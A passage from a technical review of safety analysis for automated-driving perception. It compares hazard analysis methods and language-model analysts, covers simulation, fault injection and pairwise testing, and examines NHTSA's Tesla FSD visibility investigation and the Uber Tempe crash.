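| Missing, wrong or false braking signal | Slow performance of the operating system |
| Engine not switched off when it should be | An attacker imitating a sensor |

The table shows a selection. The first row gives reason to doubt the count. "Wrong input from object detection" and "errors in the radar and camera" seem to be the same hazard, described once where the data is received and once at its source, but the researchers recorded them as separate discoveries. Looser matching would have made the methods look more alike.

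Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference between the types of hazard identified with STPA and FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed and corrupted signals, while FMEA ranked its entries by risk. The consultant scored errors in the radar and camera at 18 out of a possible 125, lower than every other entry except the attacker. The consultant assumed that such errors would leave the driver without a warning and that testing would find them fairly easily, although the same sensors also control automatic braking.

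Both analysts attributed bad sensor data to faults inside the system, such as a software defect, a failed camera or a lost signal, and neither named glare, fog or rain. STPA can include hazards that arise without a failure, but only if the analyst thinks of them.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares four methods for automatic emergency braking. In the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), an analyst lists a system's functions, describes how the result of each one normally varies, and looks for ordinary variations that could combine to cause harm. In low sun, for instance, the camera might shorten its exposure, the detector might find a pedestrian a few frames late, and the brakes might build pressure a little slowly. Each variation could be acceptable alone, but together they could cause a collision. FRAM therefore suits perception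 better than a method that starts from failed components.

Sun, Li and Zio judged the methods using the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a model of why people adopt new tools. They also discussed combining the methods. Acceptance matters because engineers will not use a method they find impractical. But it is a poor guide to how completely a method identifies hazards, since a team may prefer the method that leads to the fewest difficult questions.

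*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which an analyst asks what would happen if each function failed. It concludes that STPA is better for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive systems. For camera and lidar perception, the published comparisons only weakly support STPA's advantage. They more strongly support using more than one method, or at least more than one analyst.

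### Language models as analysts

STPA is slow, and language models can list unsafe control actions in seconds. One way to check their output is to compare it with a human analysis. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared ChatGPT's analysis of automatic emergency braking with a published STPA by human experts. But the published STPA left out the step in which analysts look for the causes of each unsafe control action, so it could not be used to check any cause ChatGPT might name, such as low sun.

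For a much larger test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified engineers had carried out under ISO 26262 in industrial projects. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car producing unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users vary.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first task was to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. The second was to rate exposure, severity and controllability, derive the integrity level and write a safety goal. The models also had to estimate how long the fault could last before it became dangerous. Each model saw three solved examples, and in half of the tests it had to write out its reasoning before answering.

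Another language model graded the descriptions against the engineers' versions on a scale from 0 to 1. Its grades agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 180 answers. Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. However, the best score for the chain of causes leading to the hazardous event was only 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the models generally described such events well.

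The ratings were also poor. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and averages the results, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Rating | Best language model | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| Integrity level | 0.261 | 0.171 |

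The simple rules used a few facts about each scenario. For example, they assigned the highest severity whenever the other road user was a pedestrian or cyclist. They still beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability, and five of the 18 on the integrity level.

When asked for written reasoning, the models made a dangerous error more often, rating 41.0% of the cases that needed level A, B or C below level A, compared with 14.9% when they were not asked. An engineer may also be less likely to question a rating that follows a careful explanation.

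Wu and colleagues traced many mistakes to two recurring problems. One was that models rating controllability often misjudged whether a driver could avoid the harm. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers gave the lowest controllability class above zero, which led to level B. The model gave the highest class, which led to level D, so its error was on the cautious side.

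Models also left out details of the scene. In the paper's example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a rear-end collision on a straight road. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope. If the model received only this text, it lost marks for omitting a detail that only the engineers knew.

*SAFARI* is good evidence that those nine models needed supervision when assigning integrity levels. It provides little evidence about whether models can find triggering conditions, because each case already supplies the malfunction and the weather, so a model could get full marks without suggesting, for example, that low sun might hide a pedestrian.

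### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

A tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis can contribute to an accident, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist or omitting a hazard. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore applied STPA to a tool of this kind that they had built, an approach they call meta-STPA. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer. Unsafe control actions include sending out a report that still contains errors, calling a model without keeping a record, and changing the model's instructions between runs.

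The researchers used these hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool and linked each rule to a part of its code. For example, the software blocks a PDF report until the errors are gone or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block. Another 21 rules cover the analysis itself, including requirements to give evidence for each hazard and make every safety constraint measurable.

The 21 rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

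Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether models would arrive at the same rules by analysing the tool. A strong pair of models produced all eight operating rules and 18 of the other 21, but the tool's instructions already contained those rules. The run without any rules is a better test, and in that run a weaker pair still mentioned six of the eight. The same pair mentioned only three when given the full set of rules. An earlier experiment had suggested that more rules led to better coverage, but the researchers report that they could not reproduce that result.

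For each command in the control structure, the tool creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill it or explain why it does not apply. This prevents omissions a tired analyst might make, but only for commands already in the diagram. The tool also goes straight from unsafe control actions to safety constraints, without a separate search for loss scenarios, the step where an analyst would normally identify low sun.

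When filling the slots for emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. No safety engineers scored the results, so the extra 138 could be real hazards, repetitions or padding. The researchers measured coverage by searching the text for certain phrases, so longer texts tended to score higher.

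### How many hazards did everybody miss?

These studies either count findings or measure agreement with a reference analysis. Neither approach works without a full list of the hazards. Suppose a perception system has 100 real triggering conditions. One method finds 30 and another finds 20, with ten found by both. The combined list has 40 conditions, so the first method appears to have found 75% of the conditions, although it found only 30% of the 100. Measuring agreement also gives no credit for a correct finding missing from the reference, or even counts it as an error.

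Sulaman and colleagues suggest that experienced analysts could compile a comprehensive list as a benchmark. This would help, but the list would omit anything those analysts overlooked.

The overlap between independent lists of hazards gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from all of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

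estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

After merging the duplicate matches in the emergency braking study, STPA found 22 hazards, FMEA found 19, and 11 were on both lists. The estimated total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The combined list has 30, so both analysts would have missed about eight. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the analysts miss hazards independently. Both worked from the same system description, and a hazard that is hard for one person to imagine is often hard for another.

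### An experiment that would count the misses

A better experiment would compare predictions with failures that happen later. Researchers would choose a car with learned perception before its release and give many teams the same documents and the same amount of time. They would randomly assign methods to the teams, leaving some teams without one. With several teams per method, the researchers could tell whether results differ more between methods than between teams using the same method.

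Each prediction would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the detector misses people in dark coats beyond 25 metres when the sun is within 10 degrees of the camera's line of sight". The researchers would seal the predictions until the car had been on the road for a year or two. People who did not know which team had made each prediction would then group the recorded failures by cause and compare them with the predictions.

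There would be too few crashes to rely on alone, so the researchers would also need records of sudden braking, driver interventions and disagreements between sensors. None of these happens when the system misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb. To find such cases, the researchers would have to label a random sample of ordinary driving, preferably with the help of an additional sensor. They could then report the share of observed failure conditions that each method had predicted. To find out how many of the other predictions were false alarms, they could run track tests like those Xing and colleagues ran with their road sweeper.

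A responsible manufacturer would fix the predicted problems before release. If a method found 30 of the 50 conditions that cause sensing failures and engineers fixed those 30, only the other 20 would cause failures on the road, and the method would appear to have predicted nothing. The researchers would therefore have to test the predictions on the unrepaired version, away from traffic, and count the confirmed ones as successes.

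A cheaper option is to use an older system whose failures are already on record and recruit analysts who have not heard of them. This is harder when the analysts are language models, which may have read the crash reports during training. Researchers could also plant weaknesses, for example by training a detector without any images of people carrying umbrellas, and see which teams find them from the documents and data. They would know how many planted weaknesses each team missed, though real ones may be harder to find.

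## Simulation and fault injection: searching for dangerous conditions

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of conditions to test, but there are soon more combinations of those conditions than they can run on a track. A computer can simulate thousands of combinations overnight without endangering anybody. Which failures it finds depends on where in the perception pipeline the engineers replace the real world with a model.

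Engineers commonly introduce dangerous conditions or errors at one of three points. They can simulate light and laser pulses in a virtual street and pass the resulting sensor data to the real detector. They can record a real street and degrade the recording before the detector processes it. Or they can skip the sensors and detector and put errors directly into the object list.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
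|---|---|---|
| Simulate the sensor physics | The real detector, and the car's response from moment to moment | Any detail of light, materials or electronics that nobody modelled |
| Degrade recorded data | The real detector, street and people | The physical cause of the degradation, and the car's response |
| Put errors into the object list | The driving software and the car's response | The reason for each error, and any pattern in the errors that nobody measured |

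### Simulating the sensors

In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the virtual lidar sends rays from the sensor to the surfaces of the scene, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). The review also notes that several robot simulators built for speed use an ideal pinhole camera. This camera has no glass to scatter sunlight, so the low sun appears as a bright disc and the dark coat keeps its full contrast. Engineers could simulate 10,000 encounters this way and wrongly conclude that low sun does no harm.

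Virtual lidars also leave out some real-world effects. The one in *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) outputs the position of each point but not the strength of its echo, so a dark coat gives the same points as a pale one. It also leaves out weather. The paper warns that algorithms tested on such clean data can fail when a real sensor produces noisy distances, missing echoes or false points from multiple reflections.

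More realistic physics takes more computing. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM* that a virtual camera has to produce images at the real camera's resolution and frame rate. For an eight-megapixel camera at 30 frames a second, that is 240 million pixels per simulated second.

Companies therefore choose a method according to what they want to learn. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries. One said that software simulation may be enough to test some functions but can't expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. The interviewees still used physical tests when sensor effects were central to what they were testing.

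### Degrading recorded data

The corruption benchmarks described earlier use recorded data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* extends the approach to more kinds of failure and adds radar. (Exteroceptive sensors observe the surroundings.) The paper sorts failures into five categories by root cause, and its open-source toolkit has 94 routines that imitate them.

| Category | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Standard |
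|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, an ageing laser | 15 | 8 | 3 | ISO 26262 |
| Environmental | Glare, fog, dirt on the sensor window | 13 | 10 | 11 | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | A sensor knocked out of alignment | 4 | 2 | 3 | ISO 26262 |
| Software | Lost or delayed frames | 6 | 4 | 6 | ISO 26262 |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens with condensation in it | 3 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 | |

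The paper calls all five categories "faults", although glare and fog are triggering conditions in ISO 21448's terms. It also treats the division between the standards as approximate. For example, a camera that drifts out of calibration with age could fall under either standard.

Most effects have four severity levels. The toolkit applies an effect to a run of consecutive frames and records how it changed each one, so developers can measure how quickly a monitoring system detects the problem. One effect delays camera images by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

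The toolkit is less suited to the car in the low sun. It applies at most one fault to each frame, and its synergistic routines do not include glare on a dirty windscreen. It also handles camera, lidar and radar separately, so users have to coordinate the routines to make the same sun affect two sensors.

The fog routine uses a plausible formula but can still give a lenient test. It weakens each lidar echo by the factor exp(−2αR) from the range equation, then deletes every point beyond the limit of visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%. With 50 metres of visibility, α is about 0.078 per metre. By the range equation, a lidar that reaches 200 metres in clear air would detect the same target only up to 26 metres away in this fog. The routine would keep a faint point on a pedestrian at 40 metres, where the real lidar would record nothing. The paper describes the visibility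 limit as a simple way to set severity, not as a model of detection range.

The published examples are illustrations and do not measure how well any detector performs. Each one applies a severe fault to a single frame from Boreas, a driving dataset. For some of the lidar and radar pictures, the researchers tried 100 random patterns and picked the one with the greatest effect. They have not calibrated the severities against damaged sensors, and they leave comparison with Boreas's own rain and snow recordings to future work. They advise users to treat results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

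The car's motion in a recording also doesn't depend on the detector's output. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the recorded car still slows down, because its driver saw the pedestrian. Engineers can avoid this problem by degrading the sensor data inside a simulator, where a missed object changes what the car does next.

Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, shortened a lidar's view in steps by deleting all points beyond a set distance, in a test with a top speed of 80 km/h. With 80, 60 or 45 metres of visibility, the car had no collisions. At 30 metres it collided in about two-thirds of runs, and at 20 and 15 metres in all of them. Collisions therefore began at some visibility between 45 and 30 metres, which an average over severities would not show.

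The threshold is reliable only if the rest of the simulation is realistic. A car travelling at 80 km/h that responds in half a second has to brake at about 7.3 metres per second squared to stop within 45 metres. This is possible on a dry road but not on a snowy one, and snow is one of the conditions that the shortened view represents.

The researchers also calculated risk by combining the collision results with the probability of each visibility level. Their probabilities fall by the same factor, about 2.7, from each level to the next, which suggests they came from a convenient formula rather than weather records. In this calculation, 20 metres is the riskiest level because 15 metres is rarer, but local weather data could change that order.

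### Putting errors into the object list

A perception error model replaces the sensors and the detector with a rule for their mistakes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed using such models in simulators, and Piazzoni and colleagues write the idea as

W̃ = W + E

where W is the set of real objects around the car, E is the perception error and W̃ is the object list that the driving software receives. The plus sign is loose, since the error can remove an object as well as shift it.

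*CoPEM* (2022) describes a simple version. For each condition, the model has one rule for whether the car detects an object and another for the errors in the object's reported position and other properties. Suppose the simulator places a pedestrian in a dark coat 40 metres ahead in low sun. The model looks up the detection rate for that condition, say 50%, and draws a random number to decide whether the car detects the pedestrian. If it does, the model shifts the pedestrian's position slightly and adds the pedestrian to the list of objects the planner receives. The planner responds, the simulator moves the car, and the process repeats.

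This is fast because it doesn't require rendering images. It also shows which errors matter for a particular planner. Piazzoni and colleagues note that one planner may handle false detections well but misclassified objects badly, while another does the reverse. They built error models from the nuScenes recordings and the open-source driving software Apollo, and used the models to compare a camera, a lidar and both together in three city scenarios.

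Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images are unnecessary if the planner receives errors with the same distribution as in reality. The argument is sound, but the condition is hard to meet. Engineers have to measure the distribution first, and a dataset with few examples of people in dark coats in low sun gives a poor estimate of the errors in that case.

The timing of the errors is also easy to get wrong. If the model draws a new random number for every frame, a detector that misses half of all frames will miss ten in a row only once in 1,024 ten-frame sequences. A real detector that misses half of the pedestrians completely has the same average, but it will miss ten frames in a row half the time. Some models reviewed by Piazzoni and colleagues do link errors over time.

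### Which errors caused collisions at a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected six types of error into the object list of a simulated car. The car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. Its simple planner looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it.

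The researchers analysed 18,356 runs, 8,695 without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection software switched on. All runs included some ordinary sensor error. The table gives the published odds ratio for each error type, which is the odds of a collision with that error divided by the odds without injection. The last column converts these ratios into approximate collision rates.

| Injected error | Odds ratio | Runs with a collision |
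|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| A real car missing from the list | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| A blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| A car that does not exist | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Wrong distances to the junction | 1.46 | 1.9% |

The last increase was not statistically significant. Missing information was therefore more dangerous than distorted or invented information, at least at this junction.

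The rates understate how dangerous an error is when present, because many injection runs contained no error. In about half of the injection runs, the software decided once, at the start, whether to apply the error for the whole run. The probability of applying it ranged from 1% to 50%, so on average about 18% of these runs contained an error. About 4.8% of these runs had a collision. If the error-free runs collided at the usual rate, roughly one in five runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

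The same arithmetic casts doubt on Nascimento and colleagues' measurements of how close the car came to other vehicles. The average distance was 8.62 metres without injection and 1.73 metres less in the group with lasting errors. But if 18% of the runs contained an error and the distance fell to zero in all of them, the average would fall by only 1.57 metres, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more convincing because the effect grew with the error probability. The odds of a collision did not clearly change at 1% or 5%, but were 8.5 times higher at 50%. The researchers recommend that future studies report how often each error was actually active.

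Details of the junction also mattered. Rotating the other cars' positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotating them to the left made no clear difference. When the missing or invented car was the third in the row, collisions were rarer than without any injection. An engineer can't assume the same ranking of errors for a pedestrian on a straight road, where a different error may be the worst.

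### Coverage as a number

Running many simulations does not show that they include the right conditions. Situation coverage measures this against a list:

coverage = situations tested / feasible situations on the list

If a list has four light conditions and three kinds of weather, and all 12 combinations are possible, a test set with 11 of them has 92% coverage. The missing combination may be low sun on a wet road. Weighting each combination by how often it occurs would make the coverage figure more relevant to ordinary driving, but missing a rare, dangerous combination would then lower the figure less.

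In the position paper *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make such a list for a camera, but report no experiments. They start from an existing catalogue of 30 factors that degrade camera data and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They then give each factor two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for a scratched lens, remove combinations that make no sense, and list the remaining combinations in a grid.

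Each of the five types of factor has its own grid: differences between individual cameras (72 situations), ageing (36), use (108), environment (12) and interaction with other systems (24). Each situation becomes part of a requirement, such as that the detector must find pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away under the conditions in row 1.

The five grids have a manageable 252 rows in total, but only because each grid combines factors of one type. Too much light in the camera belongs to the environment grid and dirt on the lens to the use grid, so no row contains both. Combining all five grids would give about 81 million situations. The method also drops factors that only cause lost frames, although lost frames can delay braking. Shahbeigi and colleagues define a "high" degree of scratching as one that impairs object detection, so engineers need to know how the detector performs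 before they can fill in the grid. The researchers leave choosing the most critical situations to future work.

ISO 34502 (2022), a standard for testing automated vehicles with scenarios, instead divides the problem by the three things a driver does: perceive, judge and operate the controls. This division comes from a framework by Japan's car manufacturers, in which a different kind of disturbance can disrupt each task.

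- Perception disturbances affect what the sensors detect, such as low sun or a dirty lens.
- Traffic disturbances come from other road users, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.
- Vehicle-control disturbances affect the car's motion, such as a side wind or a slippery road.

The division lets specialists in optics, traffic and vehicle dynamics each work through the list in their field. It also suits different kinds of simulation, since tests of traffic disturbances rarely need realistic images. But rain belongs on two of the lists because it affects both detection and braking. If a team tests these effects separately, a car could pass both tests and still fail in real rain.

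### Testing every pair

Combinatorial testing is a compromise between testing factors one at a time and testing every combination. The following example has eight factors with four levels each.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Sun | Behind the car, to the side, ahead and high, ahead and low |
| Clothing | White, grey, dark, dark with reflective strips |
| Background | Bright wall, shadowed wall, hedge, parked van |
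| Distance | 15, 25, 40 or 60 metres |
| Windscreen | Clean, dusty, wet, scratched |
| Air | Clear, haze, rain, fog |
| Pedestrian | Walking, running, squatting, pushing a pram |
| Speed | 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h |

Eight factors with four levels each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all on a track would take more than five working years. Pairwise testing requires only that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 448 combinations to cover. A single test covers 28 of them, one for each pair of factors.

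A standard design called an orthogonal array covers all 448 pairs in 32 tests, each exactly twice. Other designs need fewer than 30 tests. The track work now takes less than a day, and the tests are certain to include low sun with a dark coat.

A pairwise test set may not include low sun with a dark coat in front of a shadowed wall. The eight factors have 3,584 combinations of three levels, and each test contains 56 of them, so 32 tests cover at most half. They cover at most an eighth of the combinations of four levels. If the detector fails only when three particular conditions coincide, a test set with 100% pairwise coverage could still never trigger the failure. Covering every combination of three levels would take at least 64 tests.

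One condition can also mask another. Fog appears in eight of the 32 tests, and if the detector misses everybody in fog, engineers learn nothing from those tests about the effects of clothing or background. Some combinations, such as thick fog with direct sun, are impossible, and engineers have to replace them without losing the other pairs in the same test. A single level can also cover conditions that produce different results. For example, a detector may work with the sun 10 degrees above the road and fail at 3 degrees, though both count as "ahead and low". No design can include a factor that is missing from the table, such as umbrellas.

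In a simulator, engineers can also use each result to choose the next test. If the car stops 5 metres from the pedestrian in one run and 1 metre away in another, the software tries more variations of the second run. This finds failures faster than running a fixed list of tests. But because the search favours bad conditions, the share of runs that end in a collision does not measure how often the car would crash on the road.

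### How well simulated failures match recorded ones

These methods are useful only if the simulated failures resemble real ones, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers some of the more encouraging results. It combines physical formulas with a trained network to add rain and snow to lidar data, and reports strong agreement with real recordings on several measures of echo strength and structure. Adding the simulated data to a detector's training data also improved the detector.

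Neither result shows that a detector misses the same objects in simulated weather as in real weather. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in real snow and 20 of the same 100 in simulated snow, with only five missed in both. The miss rates are equal, but 15 of the 20 simulated misses that an engineer would study are pedestrians the detector finds in real snow.

However, Piazzoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which detectors did not transfer well between real and synthetic images. In the dataset experiments described earlier, results in synthetic fog poorly predicted how camera models ranked in real fog, and synthetic rain greatly exaggerated one camera detector's performance losses. A simulation can therefore be too harsh or too lenient, so engineers can't assume it errs on the safe side.

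A direct check of the simulation would be fairly simple. Engineers would record a parked scene with dummies in clear air and again in fog, add simulated fog to the clear recording, and compare the object lists from the real and simulated fog dummy by dummy. For low sun, they could do the same with recordings of one street at noon and shortly before sunset. If the simulation predicted the individual misses at several distances, they would have good reason to use it for combinations of conditions they had not recorded.

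## Crash investigations: what sensing limits did on the road

Crash investigations show which failures have happened on the road, while simulations only predict them. Investigators often have the car's records, so they can compare the scene with what the system detected. They can ask whether the sensor recorded too little, the model misread the recording, the developers left the situation out of the specification, or the car warned its driver too late. Most of the cases below involve more than one of these.

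### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency learned of the crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

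By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes. The report that closed the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), explains that FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough.

The investigation now focuses on that software. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with a late alert or none. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

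Suppose a driver needs 2.5 seconds after an alert to look up, understand the problem and brake, and the car then slows at 6 metres per second squared. From 100 km/h, the car travels about 134 metres before it stops, so the driver needs the alert almost five seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle at that speed. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, neither the camera nor the driver can see a stopped vehicle that far away. The software therefore has to react to the fog, because by the time it has trouble detecting a particular obstacle, a warning would come too late.

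Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean the update would have prevented those three. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

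The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. In a companion document with the same title as the closing report, NHTSA (2026) put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million, listed six more possibly related incidents, and raised concerns about both the original and updated software.

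Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners use a phone to call their car across a car park at low speed, had a similar weakness. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow partly or fully blocked the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and each car hit a parked vehicle. The users could see the blocked camera view in the app but did not stop the car. Tesla released updates in January 2025 to improve its detection of blocked cameras, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor.

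### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Many of them ask for information that a good SOTIF analysis would already contain. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the phrase "triggering conditions" refers to whatever sets off the degradation detection system, which differs from its meaning in ISO 21448. But the request under that heading also covers the ISO meaning. Tesla must describe

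- the conditions that may reduce FSD's ability to detect and plan a path
- those that the system recognises while it keeps driving
- those that make it hand control back to the driver
- those that it cannot recognise.

When a condition such as fog or glare leads to a handover, NHTSA wants to know how long FSD took to recognise the condition after it first appeared, and how long it then took to alert the driver and hand over control. NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. An engineer could use these distances to calculate a safe speed for each condition. The last item, which asks for conditions that the software fails to recognise, is the hardest to answer, because Tesla can name only those it has discovered some other way.

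NHTSA also asks about two versions of the degradation software, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training and test sets contain, and how often each version raises correct and false alarms. If the software is a trained model, as these questions imply, it can have functional insufficiencies of its own. A monitor that relies on the same cameras as the detector may also fail in the same conditions.

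False alarms give manufacturers a reason to make detection less sensitive or alerts less noticeable. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more real problems to go undetected. It also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is wrong, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it.

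In one request, NHTSA asks for emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the changes in the degradation software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but it is weak evidence of what Tesla knew because NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents. Radar would probably have helped detect some vehicles hidden by glare or fog, though less reliably if they were stationary.

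According to NHTSA's closing report, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If this means that the network reads the sensor's raw values, the feature could preserve faint differences that an image processor discards, but it could not overcome the limits of the pixels and optics. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, and its view of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

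The letter also asks Tesla whether each of 15 public statements is accurate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A footnote on its website says that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD does not make the car autonomous. These statements are compatible only if the driver can see when FSD can't, and knows when to take over. If Tesla means the claims about driving conditions literally, FSD's operational design domain includes dense fog and low sun, and its safety analysis has to cover both.

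Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or a finding that the cars have a safety defect.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whom the system detected

In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected the woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Highway Accident Report* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

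| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
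| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the software predicted motion from the object's class. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road, and her successive positions would have shown this however the software classified her.

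The system never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design did not allow for jaywalking. This was a gap in the specification, even though Uber's operator training covered jaywalkers. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing there or elsewhere between junctions.

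Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second after it recognised an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false detections. If the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alert came only 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

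Within Uber's limits on braking, the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop, a distance it covered in about two seconds at its original speed. This rough calculation leaves out any processing delay. The radar had first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software therefore had more than three seconds to recognise that she was crossing before it was too late to stop.

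Sensor limits explain little of this crash. The system reported no sensor failure. The woman became visible in the night-time camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar had detected her well before then. A benchmark that checked only whether the sensors detected an object would have counted her as detected for most of the approach.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for underestimating how easily people stop paying attention to automation. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations,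 that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked ideally, so they probably overstate the benefit.

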